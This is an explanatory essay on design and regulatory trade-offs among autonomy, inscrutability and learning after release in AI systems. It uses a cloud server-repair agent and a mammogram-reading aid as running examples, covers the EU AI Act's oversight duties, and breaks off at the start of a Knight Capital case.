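# Ethical trade-offs between autonomy, inscrutability and learning in AI system design

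## What autonomy, inscrutability and learning mean, and what each costs

Autonomy, inscrutability and learning are properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each has a practical benefit but reduces something people need to stay in charge. A system is autonomous to the degree that it acts without a person approving or directing each step. It is inscrutable to the degree that particular people cannot understand why it behaves as it does. It learns after release to the degree that use changes its behaviour in a lasting way. Berente, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, group the three as interdependent facets of AI that managers have to make decisions about, though designers face the same decisions first.

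Autonomy limits intervention, a person's ability to stop, correct or reverse an action in time to make a difference. Inscrutability limits comprehension, which means understanding a system well enough to predict, check or contest what it does. Learning after release puts stability at risk, because tested behaviour may change and evidence gathered last year may no longer apply to the system running today.

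### A server agent and a mammogram reader

Companies that run websites and apps keep engineers on call overnight in case a server fails. Microsoft sells an AI agent, Azure SRE Agent, that takes over part of this work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and SRE stands for site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running. In Microsoft's example, an alert goes off at 3:47 a.m. because an application is running short of memory. The agent acknowledges the alert and checks the monitoring data, which show that memory use has climbed over two hours to 94%. It finds that nobody has recently installed new code and that a restart resolved an earlier incident in its stored records, so it recommends a restart. Depending on a setting, it either waits for an engineer to press a button or restarts the application immediately. It then confirms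 that memory use has dropped to 42%.

Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, examines mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlights suspicious regions, each with its own score. Its developers trained the version in that study on more than 200,000 mammograms. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the software is intended as a reading aid. It cannot call a woman back for tests, and in that study's screening programme radiologists decided whether each woman continued with routine screening or returned for further examination.

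### Written programs and trained networks

In an ordinary program, people write the instructions. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer put that feature there. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this example to contrast ordinary software with systems that generate text. When one of those systems summarises a financial document, he says, nobody knows precisely why it used certain words rather than others. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

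In simplified terms, a neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. An input such as an image enters as numbers, each layer multiplies and combines them, and the last layer produces an output such as a risk score. At first the weights are random and the outputs useless. During training, a procedure compares each output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the kind of network inside the server agent, the basic task is to predict the next word of a text. The finished weights hold whatever patterns reduced the error. No person wrote those patterns down as rules, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the resulting strategies as ones that "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

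Some AI is closer to an ordinary program. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that people supply the knowledge in rule-based or symbolic systems by hand. Such a system can still be hard to understand, because it can reason at a depth no person could match.

The word "learning" covers two different processes. Developers train a system before release, and some systems also learn after release from whatever data they receive in use, for example in a hospital or a data centre. A network can do all of its learning in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* blurs this distinction when it describes learning programs as evolving whenever new data or feedback arrives. That is true of some systems, but not of frozen ones, whose behaviour-determining parts stay the same between tested releases. A buyer therefore can't tell from the term "machine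 learning" on a product sheet whether the product will keep learning in use.

### Autonomy and the chance to intervene

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. On this view, autonomy is a design choice rather than an automatic result of better technology. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a narrow, simple task.

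The server agent bears them out, since it offers both ends of the range in one product. In Review mode it proposes a repair for an engineer to approve or deny, while in Autonomous mode it carries out the repair and reports afterwards. Both modes use the same model and tools. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on production systems, the ones customers use, and makes it the agent-wide default. Yet each incident response plan and scheduled task starts as Autonomous unless someone changes the setting. That default is also a design decision about autonomy, and a busy team may never notice it has accepted it.

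Autonomy is easy to confuse with reach, which is what a system can affect through its tools, permissions, data and physical effects. Feng and colleagues call something close to reach "agency", and give two examples to distinguish it from autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has high autonomy and very little reach. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and a lot of reach. Microsoft's agent has separate controls for the two. The run mode determines whether it must ask, and the permissions a customer grants determine which servers it can access.

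Philosophers have objected to how engineers use the word "autonomy", which in ethics usually means the self-determination of responsible persons, who can justify what they do. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint that calling machines autonomous blurs the line between autonomy and mere automatism, but concedes that learning systems run more independently than a coffee machine and that the boundary is fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats technical autonomy as a weaker notion, relative to human control and a matter of degree. In this sense, a system can have considerable autonomy without being responsible for anything.

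Designers want autonomy for speed and scale. An engineer woken by an alert at 2 a.m. has to collect data from several sources, trace which services depend on which, and form hypotheses. InfoQ (2026) quotes an architect at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, who says this routinely takes hours. AWS sells a rival agent and publishes customer results, including figures from Amazon's own advertising division for April and May 2026. Across nine teams there, investigation time dropped by 58% and the average time to resolve an incident improved by 33%. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. They are also limited evidence for autonomy, because the agent mostly diagnosed problems, and the division had only begun to experiment with agents that ship repairs on their own. Much of the gain seems to be available while a person still approves the fix. The case for more autonomy is stronger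 where the actions are so many and so small that few people would want to approve each one, such as tightening security settings across dozens of storage accounts, which Microsoft lists among its agent's uses.

In Autonomous mode, an engineer loses the chance to review an action before it happens. Microsoft's sample proposal warns that a restart may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds. In Review mode, someone can read that warning and wait for a quieter hour, but in Autonomous mode the interruption is over before anyone reads the report. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons cover only operations on the cloud infrastructure, so emails and chat messages go out without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

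Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can intervene, either by approving each action or by watching and interrupting. Its value depends as much on whether people are paying attention and can act in time as on whether they have a way to intervene.

### Inscrutability and the ability to comprehend

Many sources call inscrutability "opacity". One advantage of the term "inscrutability" is that researchers have defined it relative to the observer. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) adopts Berente and colleagues' definition of it as a lack of intelligibility "in relation to a specific party", so the same system can be clear to one person and inscrutable to another.

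A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, is at the low end of inscrutability. A patient person can follow a case from the first question to the verdict. The mammogram reader is near the high end, though how inscrutable it is depends on who is looking. The radiologist sees a score and a highlighted region and can examine that region, but neither explains why the examination scored 8 and not 6. The woman who had the mammogram sees even less. The developers know the network's architecture and what went into its training, but they have no list of rules to consult.

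Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide inscrutability into a technical part, where nobody can trace how a model gets from input to output, and a social part, where a specialist can trace it but the explanation means nothing to the doctor or insurance agent who needs it. Secrecy is a further source. ScreenPoint keeps Transpara's detailed training data proprietary, which adds a layer of inscrutability unrelated to neural networks. The company could remove that layer by publishing the data, without making the software less accurate.

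Designers accept inscrutability to get accuracy on hard tasks for which people cannot write adequate rules. Experienced radiologists, for example, can recognise a suspicious shadow without being able to spell out every feature that makes it so, and a network can learn from examples without that description. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that models with traceable logic, such as decision trees and linear regression, tend to perform less well than opaque ones. The pattern is common, but a designer still has to check whether it holds for the task at hand.

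Inscrutability makes it harder for users to catch a model's mistakes and to settle who is accountable for a decision. It can also lead people to reject correct answers. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in which experts dismissed potentially helpful output because it came without an explanation. The server agent lists its evidence in plain English: memory climbing since 1:30, no recent installations, and a past restart that worked. An engineer can check each of these facts, which is very useful. But the network also generates this list, which may leave out whatever tipped the recommendation towards a restart.

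### Learning after release and the value of old tests

A system can learn after release through stored memory, rewritten instructions or changed weights. The usual term for this in legal and policy texts is "adaptiveness". The OECD's examples are a speech recogniser that adjusts to a person's voice and a music service that adjusts to a listener's taste.

The server agent learns by keeping notes, which requires no change to its language model's weights. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent evaluates each conversation 30 minutes after it goes quiet and records the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the steps that failed. It also writes longer notes by topic during conversations. One overview file of about 2,000 characters loads automatically at the start of every later session. AWS's agent has a similar feature called "learned skills", which it builds from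 how a customer's own team resolves particular kinds of incident.

Learning lets a system adapt to conditions that no developer could have known in advance. One of Microsoft's examples of a saved lesson is that a certain service cannot grow past ten copies because of a quota, which is true of one company, perhaps for one year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described comparable benefits in medicine in 2019. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* lists adjusting to the local patient population, adjusting to a particular physician's preferences, and improving as more data come in. A system that does not learn after deployment lacks these benefits and can become outdated as conditions change.

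The drawback of learning, according to the same FDA paper, is that an adaptive algorithm may give different outputs for the same inputs before and after an update. The day before the incident whose record prompted the 3:47 recommendation, the server agent might have recommended something else for the same alert and memory readings. If the restart in that incident merely hid a slow leak in the code, the agent has filed a poor remedy under "steps that worked", and its next recommendation will build on that record.

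Test results apply to the version of a system that was tested. The OECD concludes that later adaptation may invalidate assurances given at release. It adds that a full assurance would have to cover every future version under every possible course of incoming data, which is far harder than assuring a static system. Existing institutions mostly assume that systems are static. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that US device review evaluates a product at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use.

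Evidence about an AI system is easier to reuse when the system stays the same, as the mammogram reader shows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used version 1.7.3 without recalibrating it for the German clinics in the study. According to the manufacturer, that version has the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, which an earlier randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, had tested. If the manufacturer is right, the trial's evidence about the software applies to version 1.7.3 too, though the German clinics and their patients may still differ from the Swedish ones. That inference would be harder to make if each hospital's copy had been adjusting itself since installation.

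### Who gains, who bears the risk, and who answers

These trade-offs are ethical as well as technical because the gains and the risks often fall to different people. A company that runs its server agent in Autonomous mode saves on labour, and its engineers can sleep through the night. If the agent restarts the wrong application, customers lose service, although they had no say in the setting and probably do not know that it exists. In a use that *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes, the mammogram software replaces one of two radiologists for images with low scores. The clinic saves reading time. Women also gain if the software is accurate and the freed hours go to harder cases, but a woman whose tumour received a low score loses the second radiologist's reading.

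The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a problem as part of AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Everyone agrees that missed cancers are bad, but people disagree about how much risk of them a clinic may impose for what benefit, and about whether the women concerned are owed an explanation or only a good average result. Courts have sometimes ruled on whether an explanation is owed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention a Dutch government system that the courts found unlawful because its opacity denied people a meaningful explanation of decisions that affected their lives.

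A human also has to answer for the outcome. The OECD holds that responsibility for AI systems ultimately rests with humans, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) denies that machines can properly be said to decide or choose anything. Neither position settles which humans are responsible. Suppose the 3:47 restart corrupts a customer's order. The candidates include the engineer on call, the manager who left the response plan in Autonomous mode, the colleague whose hasty fix in January became a stored lesson, and Microsoft. The agent's log records which command ran, when, and on what grounds, but an investigator who finds this very helpful still has to decide who is to blame. The engineer is the easiest person to name but may be the least fair choice, because the engineer was asleep at the time, could not trace the network's computation,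 and knew only how the agent behaved before its latest lessons.

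## Placing a system on the three dimensions, in research frameworks and in law

Two engineers can disagree about whether Microsoft's server agent is safe because one pictures it in Review mode and the other in Autonomous mode. They need a shared description of the system before they can argue usefully about risk. Researchers have proposed several lists of properties for such descriptions, and legislators have written others into legal definitions of AI. The choice of list matters because reviewers seldom examine properties that aren't on their form.

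### Three facets at a moving frontier

Berente and colleagues set out autonomy, learning and inscrutability in an editorial for a special issue of the information systems journal *MIS Quarterly*. They treat AI as a moving frontier of computing. At any given time, the term covers computing that takes human intelligence as its reference point and tackles harder decisions than before. Hasan's (2026) dissertation, *Managing Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*, builds on the editorial and gives the example of rule-based expert systems that helped firms decide how to expand abroad. These systems counted as AI in the 1990s, but many people today would not call them that.

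The frontier has two dimensions, performance and scope. Performance is the ability to handle increasingly complex tasks, and scope is the range of settings in which people use AI. Hasan notes that the two grow together, so managers have to deal with both. If the server agent diagnoses memory faults well, its owner will probably try it next on network faults, where nobody has checked how well it performs.

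In Hasan's summary of the editorial, autonomy is an increasing capacity to act without human intervention, learning is automatic improvement through data and experience, and inscrutability is the growing difficulty people have in understanding models and their outputs. The definitions of autonomy and inscrutability describe trends in AI as a whole, but a designer has to place a single product, which may not follow the trend. For example, a company can build an AI system this year that is less autonomous than the one it sold last year.

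This definition of learning includes training, so the mammogram reader ranks high on learning even if its maker freezes each version. Anyone applying the framework to a product should therefore record training separately from learning after release.

### How the facets depend on one another

Berente and colleagues call autonomy, learning and inscrutability interdependent, which means that a manager cannot make decisions about one without considering the others. In the server agent, they can affect each other in several ways.

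Learning can increase inscrutability. If an engineer works out in March why the agent tends to choose restarts, her explanation may be wrong by June because the agent has since added notes from dozens of incidents. Inscrutability can increase autonomy even if nobody changes the settings. An engineer who can't judge a recommendation has little reason to refuse it, and if she approves everything, Review mode differs from Autonomous mode mainly in being slower. Autonomy also affects learning, because an agent that acts alone later learns from records of its own actions, and nobody is there to catch a poor remedy before the agent stores it as a lesson.

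Learning can also affect autonomy. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on authorship, inventorship and liability, describes agents that adjust how much initiative they take according to users' reactions. If a user complains that the agent overstepped, it may hold back next time, and if the user is pleased, it may do more unasked. The degree of autonomy then depends on a history of interactions that no designer chose. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it supports keeping the limits on autonomy outside the part of the system that learns. Microsoft's run mode does this, since feedback may change which repairs the agent proposes, but a customer's setting determines whether it has to ask.

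A facet can also conflict with values that the framework does not list. Peukert (2023), in *Inscrutability versus Privacy and Automation versus Labor in Human-Centered AI*, argues that inscrutability undermines both privacy and accountability. Neural networks find correlations that people can neither foresee nor fully understand, so nobody can guarantee that a person in the data will stay anonymous. Peukert adds that making a system more transparent also harms privacy, and concludes that the dilemma has no obvious solution. Peukert offers this part as a preliminary thought experiment, and it is too strong as a general claim because the harm depends on what someone discloses and to whom. Publishing the mammograms behind Transpara would expose patients, but telling a woman which region of her own image raised her score exposes nobody else.

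### Rival lists of dimensions

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted to show that a machine could be a moral agent, meaning something whose actions can be good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states. They describe an agent as having a state and transition rules that determine its next state. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change its transition rules.

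The server agent has all three properties: an alert changes its state, it writes notes unprompted, and those notes change how it handles the next alert. The mammogram reader is interactive, but it waits for an image and processes every image by the same rules. The server agent is autonomous in this sense whatever its run mode, because even when it must wait for approval before every repair, it can still change its own state unprompted. A designer who cares about intervention needs to know whether the agent depends on approval, but Floridi and Sanders' definition doesn't cover this.

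They do point out, as later frameworks tend not to, that each property holds only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe the system by. Suppose an engineer sees only an agent's alerts and recommendations. If the same alert led to a restart on Monday and to something else on Friday, the agent's rules seem to have changed. A colleague who can read the agent's notes sees that a stored file has grown while the procedure for consulting it has stayed the same. For an observer who can see the rules as part of the stored state, adaptability follows from the other two properties. Whether a system has "changed" therefore depends partly on where someone draws its boundary, which matters for the law on modified systems.

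Floridi and Sanders leave inscrutability off their list, and they deliberately separate the morality of an agent from responsibility for what it does. They call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold set on what observers can measure, and evil if any action violates it. For the server agent, a company could set the threshold as a limit on seconds of lost service, though a person would still have to choose the number. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replied that Floridi and Sanders had not explored deeply the questions that designers need answered, such as whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. In the 3:47 case, the question is whether Microsoft is responsible for a lesson that its agent wrote in a customer's system.

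*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) adds accountability, responsibility and transparency to the older trio of autonomy, interactivity and adaptability. Transparency includes being able to inspect a system's algorithms, its data and where the data came from. Dignum also asks designers to make sure that anyone who has to intervene has enough information at that moment. This brings comprehension back as something designers owe to people, with good reason, since people can make little use of a stop button if they cannot tell when to press it.

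Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, track relationships between people and systems along three dimensions. Decision authority is about who ultimately decides, and ranges from a purely advisory system to one with independent decision rights. Process autonomy is the extent to which a system runs without human intervention or supervision. Accountability configuration is how responsibility is shared, including how people can contest a decision and have it put right.

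Separating authority from process autonomy is useful. In one of their examples, a financial algorithm runs by itself all day. If it flags suspicious payments for a person to review, it has high process autonomy but little authority. If it declines the payments automatically, it has much more authority and needs stronger safeguards, though it may run just as independently. The server agent in Review mode resembles the flagging algorithm, since it investigates alone and then has to ask.

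Engin and Hand treat learning as one of the causes that move a system along their three dimensions, not as a dimension itself. They name thresholds at which oversight should change. One is when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is when knowing how a system works is no longer enough and supervisors have to check its results instead, which is the closest the framework gets to inscrutability. A hospital could watch for such shifts by recording how often clinicians override the software. If overrides nearly vanish, an advisory tool may now be making the decisions in practice. Overrides are easy to record, but a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right, so the hospital would also have to examine some of the accepted recommendations.

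Engin and Hand compare their thresholds to those for body mass index, where fixed cut-offs on a continuous scale define "overweight" and "obese". Height and weight are easy to measure, but Engin and Hand acknowledge that placing a system on their dimensions is hard and that standard methods for doing so do not exist yet.

Christopher Wissuchek and Patrick Zschech's 2025 typology of agentic AI systems uses eight dimensions, each with ordered levels, to grade how far a system can reason and how far it can act on its surroundings. The extra detail helps in comparing agents, but the typology covers little about how well people can understand them. Hasan also drops inscrutability, and proposes autonomy, interactivity, learning and appearance as the dimensions. These suit Hasan's subject, which is how firms can protect users of products such as chatbots and humanoid robots across borders. A human-like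 appearance can mislead a lonely user of such products, though it hardly matters for software that restarts servers.

Hasan also tabulates six sets of characteristics from earlier research. Only Berente and colleagues' list and a 2025 list include some form of opacity. The 2025 list calls it "black box perception" and also includes a system's superiority at its task and its constantly changing nature. Inscrutability is easy to leave out because it depends partly on the observer. A designer can look up an agent's permissions in a settings file, but has to ask radiologists what they understand about a system. Berente and colleagues' three facets remain the best starting point for design because they include inscrutability.

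### The objection that the facets omit stakes and reach

Two systems can match on all three facets and still clearly need to be handled differently. The same server agent, in the same mode and with the same notes, could be installed at a photo-sharing site and at a hospital's patient-records service. Its autonomy, inscrutability and learning would be the same in both places, but a mistaken restart would delay holiday pictures at the first and might delay treatment at the second. Engin and Hand similarly argue that a language model's risk comes from how people use it, since the same model, unchanged, can summarise articles or support clinical decisions.

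The facets leave out both stakes, meaning how bad an error would be and for whom, and reach, meaning how much a system can affect. Feng and colleagues' example of the calculator agent showed that a system can run unsupervised all day and affect almost nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, respond by grading autonomy alongside efficacy, roughly a system's power to affect its environment. They reject full autonomy as a goal because the person in charge loses control, but they allow an exception that depends on the system's efficacy.

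Berente and colleagues' account of the frontier includes scope, which a defender could cite, but scope measures how widely people use AI and doesn't indicate how much harm one installation can do. An assistant used in a million offices may have a wide scope but little reach in each.

The objection is right that the three properties alone cannot settle whether a system is acceptable. It is a weaker argument for abandoning them, because stakes and reach cannot replace them. A designer who knows that the hospital's records matter a great deal still may not know whether staff could stop a bad restart or whether last month's tests still apply. The practical answer is to record reach and stakes alongside the three properties. Reach is part of the design, since someone grants each permission. Stakes depend on where the system is used, so the customer often knows them better than the manufacturer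 does.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness in legal definitions

Like research frameworks, laws on AI select certain properties, draw lines and attach duties to systems on one side. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", in the definition Hasan quotes. Such systems also infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

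The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A system needs some autonomy to fall under the definition, but the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen mammogram reader is still an AI system in law.

The definition does not mention inscrutability. The closest term is "infers", which separates AI from programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. This distinction depends on how a system works, not on how well anyone understands it. A small decision tree learned from data can count as AI even if every user can follow it, while a huge hand-written program that its users cannot understand may fall outside the Act.

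The OECD's 2023 definition uses nearly the same words as the EU's, but states in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment. The definitions differ more in function than in wording, because the OECD's gives governments a common description, while the EU's determines whether a company has legal obligations.

The British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) characterised AI by its "adaptivity" and "autonomy" instead of giving it a rigid legal definition. It explained that autonomy makes it hard for regulators to assign responsibility for outcomes, while adaptivity makes a system's logic hard to explain, because training lets systems find patterns that people often cannot discern. The white paper therefore treats inscrutability as a consequence of adaptivity.

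The British white paper also defines adaptivity differently from the EU's recitals. Its definition covers systems trained "once or continually", so the frozen mammogram reader is adaptive under the white paper but not under the recitals. A supplier asked whether the reader is adaptive could truthfully answer yes to a British customer and no to a German one. A buyer can avoid the confusion by asking which parts of the system can change between tested releases, and what makes them change.

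Britain left existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and the ability to contest a decision, within their own fields. This lets a medical regulator consider the stakes of a medical use directly. It also means that a company selling one agent to hospitals, banks and shops must satisfy several regulators, each free to interpret the principles in its own way.

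### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU Act classifies systems by their stakes before it addresses the three properties. Its most detailed design duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A highly autonomous system used for an unimportant task can therefore be exempt from these duties.

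Article 13 addresses comprehension. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, the oversight it needs and any planned changes to it. The article does not require a provider to explain every internal calculation, so a neural network can comply. It also does not require transparency towards the people whom the output concerns. Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation of a decision, but only for the listed uses. It does not cover a woman whose mammogram is analysed by software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

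Article 14 addresses intervention. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures have to match its risks, its level of autonomy and the context. Those measures should enable a supervisor to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
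- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Much of this list concerns comprehension, although the article is about oversight. The drafters therefore recognised that a supervisor who cannot interpret an output is poorly placed to override it, a dependence like the one between Berente and colleagues' facets. The Act also names automation bias, but requiring a provider to make supervisors aware of the bias does not guarantee that they will resist it.

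Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires consistent performance over a system's lifetime. If a system keeps learning after release, its providers must also take measures to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose a recruitment system recommends mostly graduates of one university, the employer hires them, and the system then learns from the records of those hires. The records will appear to support the system's preference for those graduates, even though its own recommendations led to the hires.

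Article 43 deals with stability by requiring a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. US rules on planned changes to medical devices are based on a similar idea. The Act's exemption makes lawful learning possible, because without it a system could need a new assessment every time it adapted in a way that affected compliance. It works best where a provider can state limits in advance, for example that an alarm threshold will adjust only within a tested range.

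None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the duties start will generally be exempt from them until their design changes significantly, though separate rules cover systems that public authorities use. A manufacturer therefore has some incentive to leave an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer or easier to understand.

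### Where AI agents fit the duties badly

The duties assume that a provider can describe a system's purpose, autonomy and future changes before selling it. All three are harder to describe for AI agents.

Purpose is hard to classify because a customer can use one agent for many jobs. Engin and Hand object to fixed risk tiers because the same system may need little oversight in one task and a lot in the next. The Act partly addresses this by placing the provider's duties on a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This rule works well enough when a firm makes the change deliberately, for example by turning a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants. It works less well when an employee asks an office agent to rank some job applications, because nobody has decided to deploy a recruitment system and the company may not have access to the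 technical information that a provider needs.

Autonomy is hard to place because it can change without a new release. Engin and Hand give the example of an emergency dispatch system in which people make most decisions at first. As the city scales it up, the system acts more independently in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. They conclude that static categories cannot capture this shift. The EU Act handles this case better than they suggest, because it classes emergency dispatch as high-risk from the start, however much people decide themselves, and ties oversight to the level of autonomy. Even so, the provider of a high-risk system may design oversight for the early stage while the city is already running the later one.

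Their credit-scoring example is harder to handle under the law. Reviewers increasingly deferred to tools that firms had classified as decision support, until the tools were in effect making the decisions. The reviewers' behaviour had changed but the software had not, so an assessor looking for a substantial modification to the software would have found none. To detect the change, an assessor would have to look at how often reviewers disagreed with the software and what happened when they did.

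Future changes are difficult to document in advance because an agent can learn things its provider could not have listed. Microsoft can document that the server agent will write notes, how long the overview file may be, and when it loads. It cannot document the lesson about a customer's ten-copy quota, because the agent learns it only from that customer's incidents. If a high-risk agent had such a memory, its provider could argue that the planned change was the note-taking mechanism and that each note falls within it. A regulator could reply that the notes alter the agent's performance and that nobody assessed them. Article 43 covers both "changes" and the system's "performance", which favours the regulator when a note makes the agent behave in ways the provider did not document. The two sides disagree because they describe the agent at different levels of abstraction, in Floridi and Sanders'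 sense, with the provider describing a stable mechanism and the regulator describing changing behaviour.

An agent may behave differently on two runs even if it has learned nothing. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* locates randomness in the agent's choice of action at each step, in the way earlier steps shape later ones, and in how the agent interprets feedback. For a long task, a provider therefore has to show consistent performance across many possible paths. A single successful run is weak evidence, and average accuracy may hide rare failures, such as deleting a database.

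Engin and Hand would keep the Act's risk tiers as a baseline and track each system's movement within them. They also warn that changing rules too often creates uncertainty, much as a statistical model can overfit noise. Their proposal suits agents better than a single assessment does, but it shifts much of the work to deployers, who see how people use the system. A large hospital can measure override rates and review samples of decisions, but a small clinic may have nobody with the time to do so.

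### Placing the server agent and the mammogram reader

We can describe the two running examples using the three properties, plus reach and stakes. Each entry covers a particular arrangement, because the same product can occupy different positions in different arrangements.

| | Server agent | Mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low for repairs in Review mode, high in Autonomous mode | Low as a reading aid, higher where a low score removes the second radiologist |
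| Inscrutability | Engineers can check the evidence it lists but not the computation behind the recommendation; customers usually see nothing | Radiologists see a score and marked regions without reasons; the women concerned see less |
| Learning after release | Yes, through notes that influence later sessions | None within a frozen version |
| Reach | Whatever servers and messaging tools the customer's permissions allow | A score and marks on a screen |
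| Stakes | Lost service, and worse if the servers support something vital | A missed cancer or an unnecessary recall |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk for an ordinary website; possibly high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure | High-risk under the Act as adopted if the device needs outside assessment, with duties from August 2028 |

The server agent is more autonomous and learns more than the mammogram reader, yet for most customers the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it. They will apply to the mammogram reader, even though it may take no action on its own and may stay the same for years. This is reasonable given the harm a missed cancer can do. Where those duties don't apply, a company running the server agent in Autonomous mode must largely decide for itself how much oversight to provide.

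Each column also needs the setting and the date. Review mode is the server agent's general default, but a particular response plan may be running as Autonomous. The mammogram reader's autonomy depends on what the clinic does with a low score. If the clinic stops sending low-scoring images to a second radiologist, it gives the software more autonomy without installing anything new.

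## Deciding how much a system may do without a person

A company that switches Microsoft's server agent to Autonomous mode gives up the chance to approve its repairs, but engineers may still be able to stop or reverse a bad one. Whether they can depends on time. Someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm becomes permanent:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone*

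If people need more time to intervene than the system's action takes to cause harm, they can watch the harm happen but can't prevent it, however good their controls are. Both times are counted from the moment the system starts the action.

Aviation researchers have long reasoned in a similar way. *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002) describes a 1999 analysis in which Inagaki compared human and automatic control when time is short. Inagaki defined time criticality as the time available after an abnormal event, such as an engine failure just before the speed at which a pilot can no longer safely abandon take-off. A related analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) considered only the accuracy of decisions. But a pilot with better judgement than the automation may still be the wrong choice if there is too little time to use that judgement.

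### A slow action and a fast one

Suppose the server agent mistakes a harmless test for heavy traffic and starts extra copies of an application. Each copy adds to the cloud bill, and the team's budget can absorb about six hours of waste. On a weekday afternoon, an engineer sees the notification after 20 minutes, spends 15 minutes finding the cause, 5 deciding to remove the copies and 5 removing them. That takes 45 minutes, well within the six hours. If the agent makes the same mistake at 11 p.m. and nobody reads the notification until 7 a.m., the waste exceeds the budget before anyone can respond, so the action fails the test at night even though it passes in the afternoon.

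A restart is much faster, and any unfinished orders that the application holds only in memory may be lost within seconds of the command. An engineer watching the screen could hardly read the notification in that time, so better alerts won't help. The company can make the agent ask first, or make the action less harmful, for example by saving the orders and moving customers to another copy of the application before restarting.

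Asking first can also do harm. At 3:47 a.m. memory use stood at 94%, and an application that runs out of memory can crash and lose the same orders. A designer therefore has to compare the harm a wrong restart could do with the harm that could occur while the agent waits for an answer.

The estimates should allow for a bad night as well as an average day. Each part of the left side also needs its own remedy. A loud alert reduces the time it takes to notice a problem, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't work out what the alert means. How well people review a system's actions under pressure should be measured rather than assumed.

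### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, failed this test in 2012 with a program far simpler than today's AI agents. The program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

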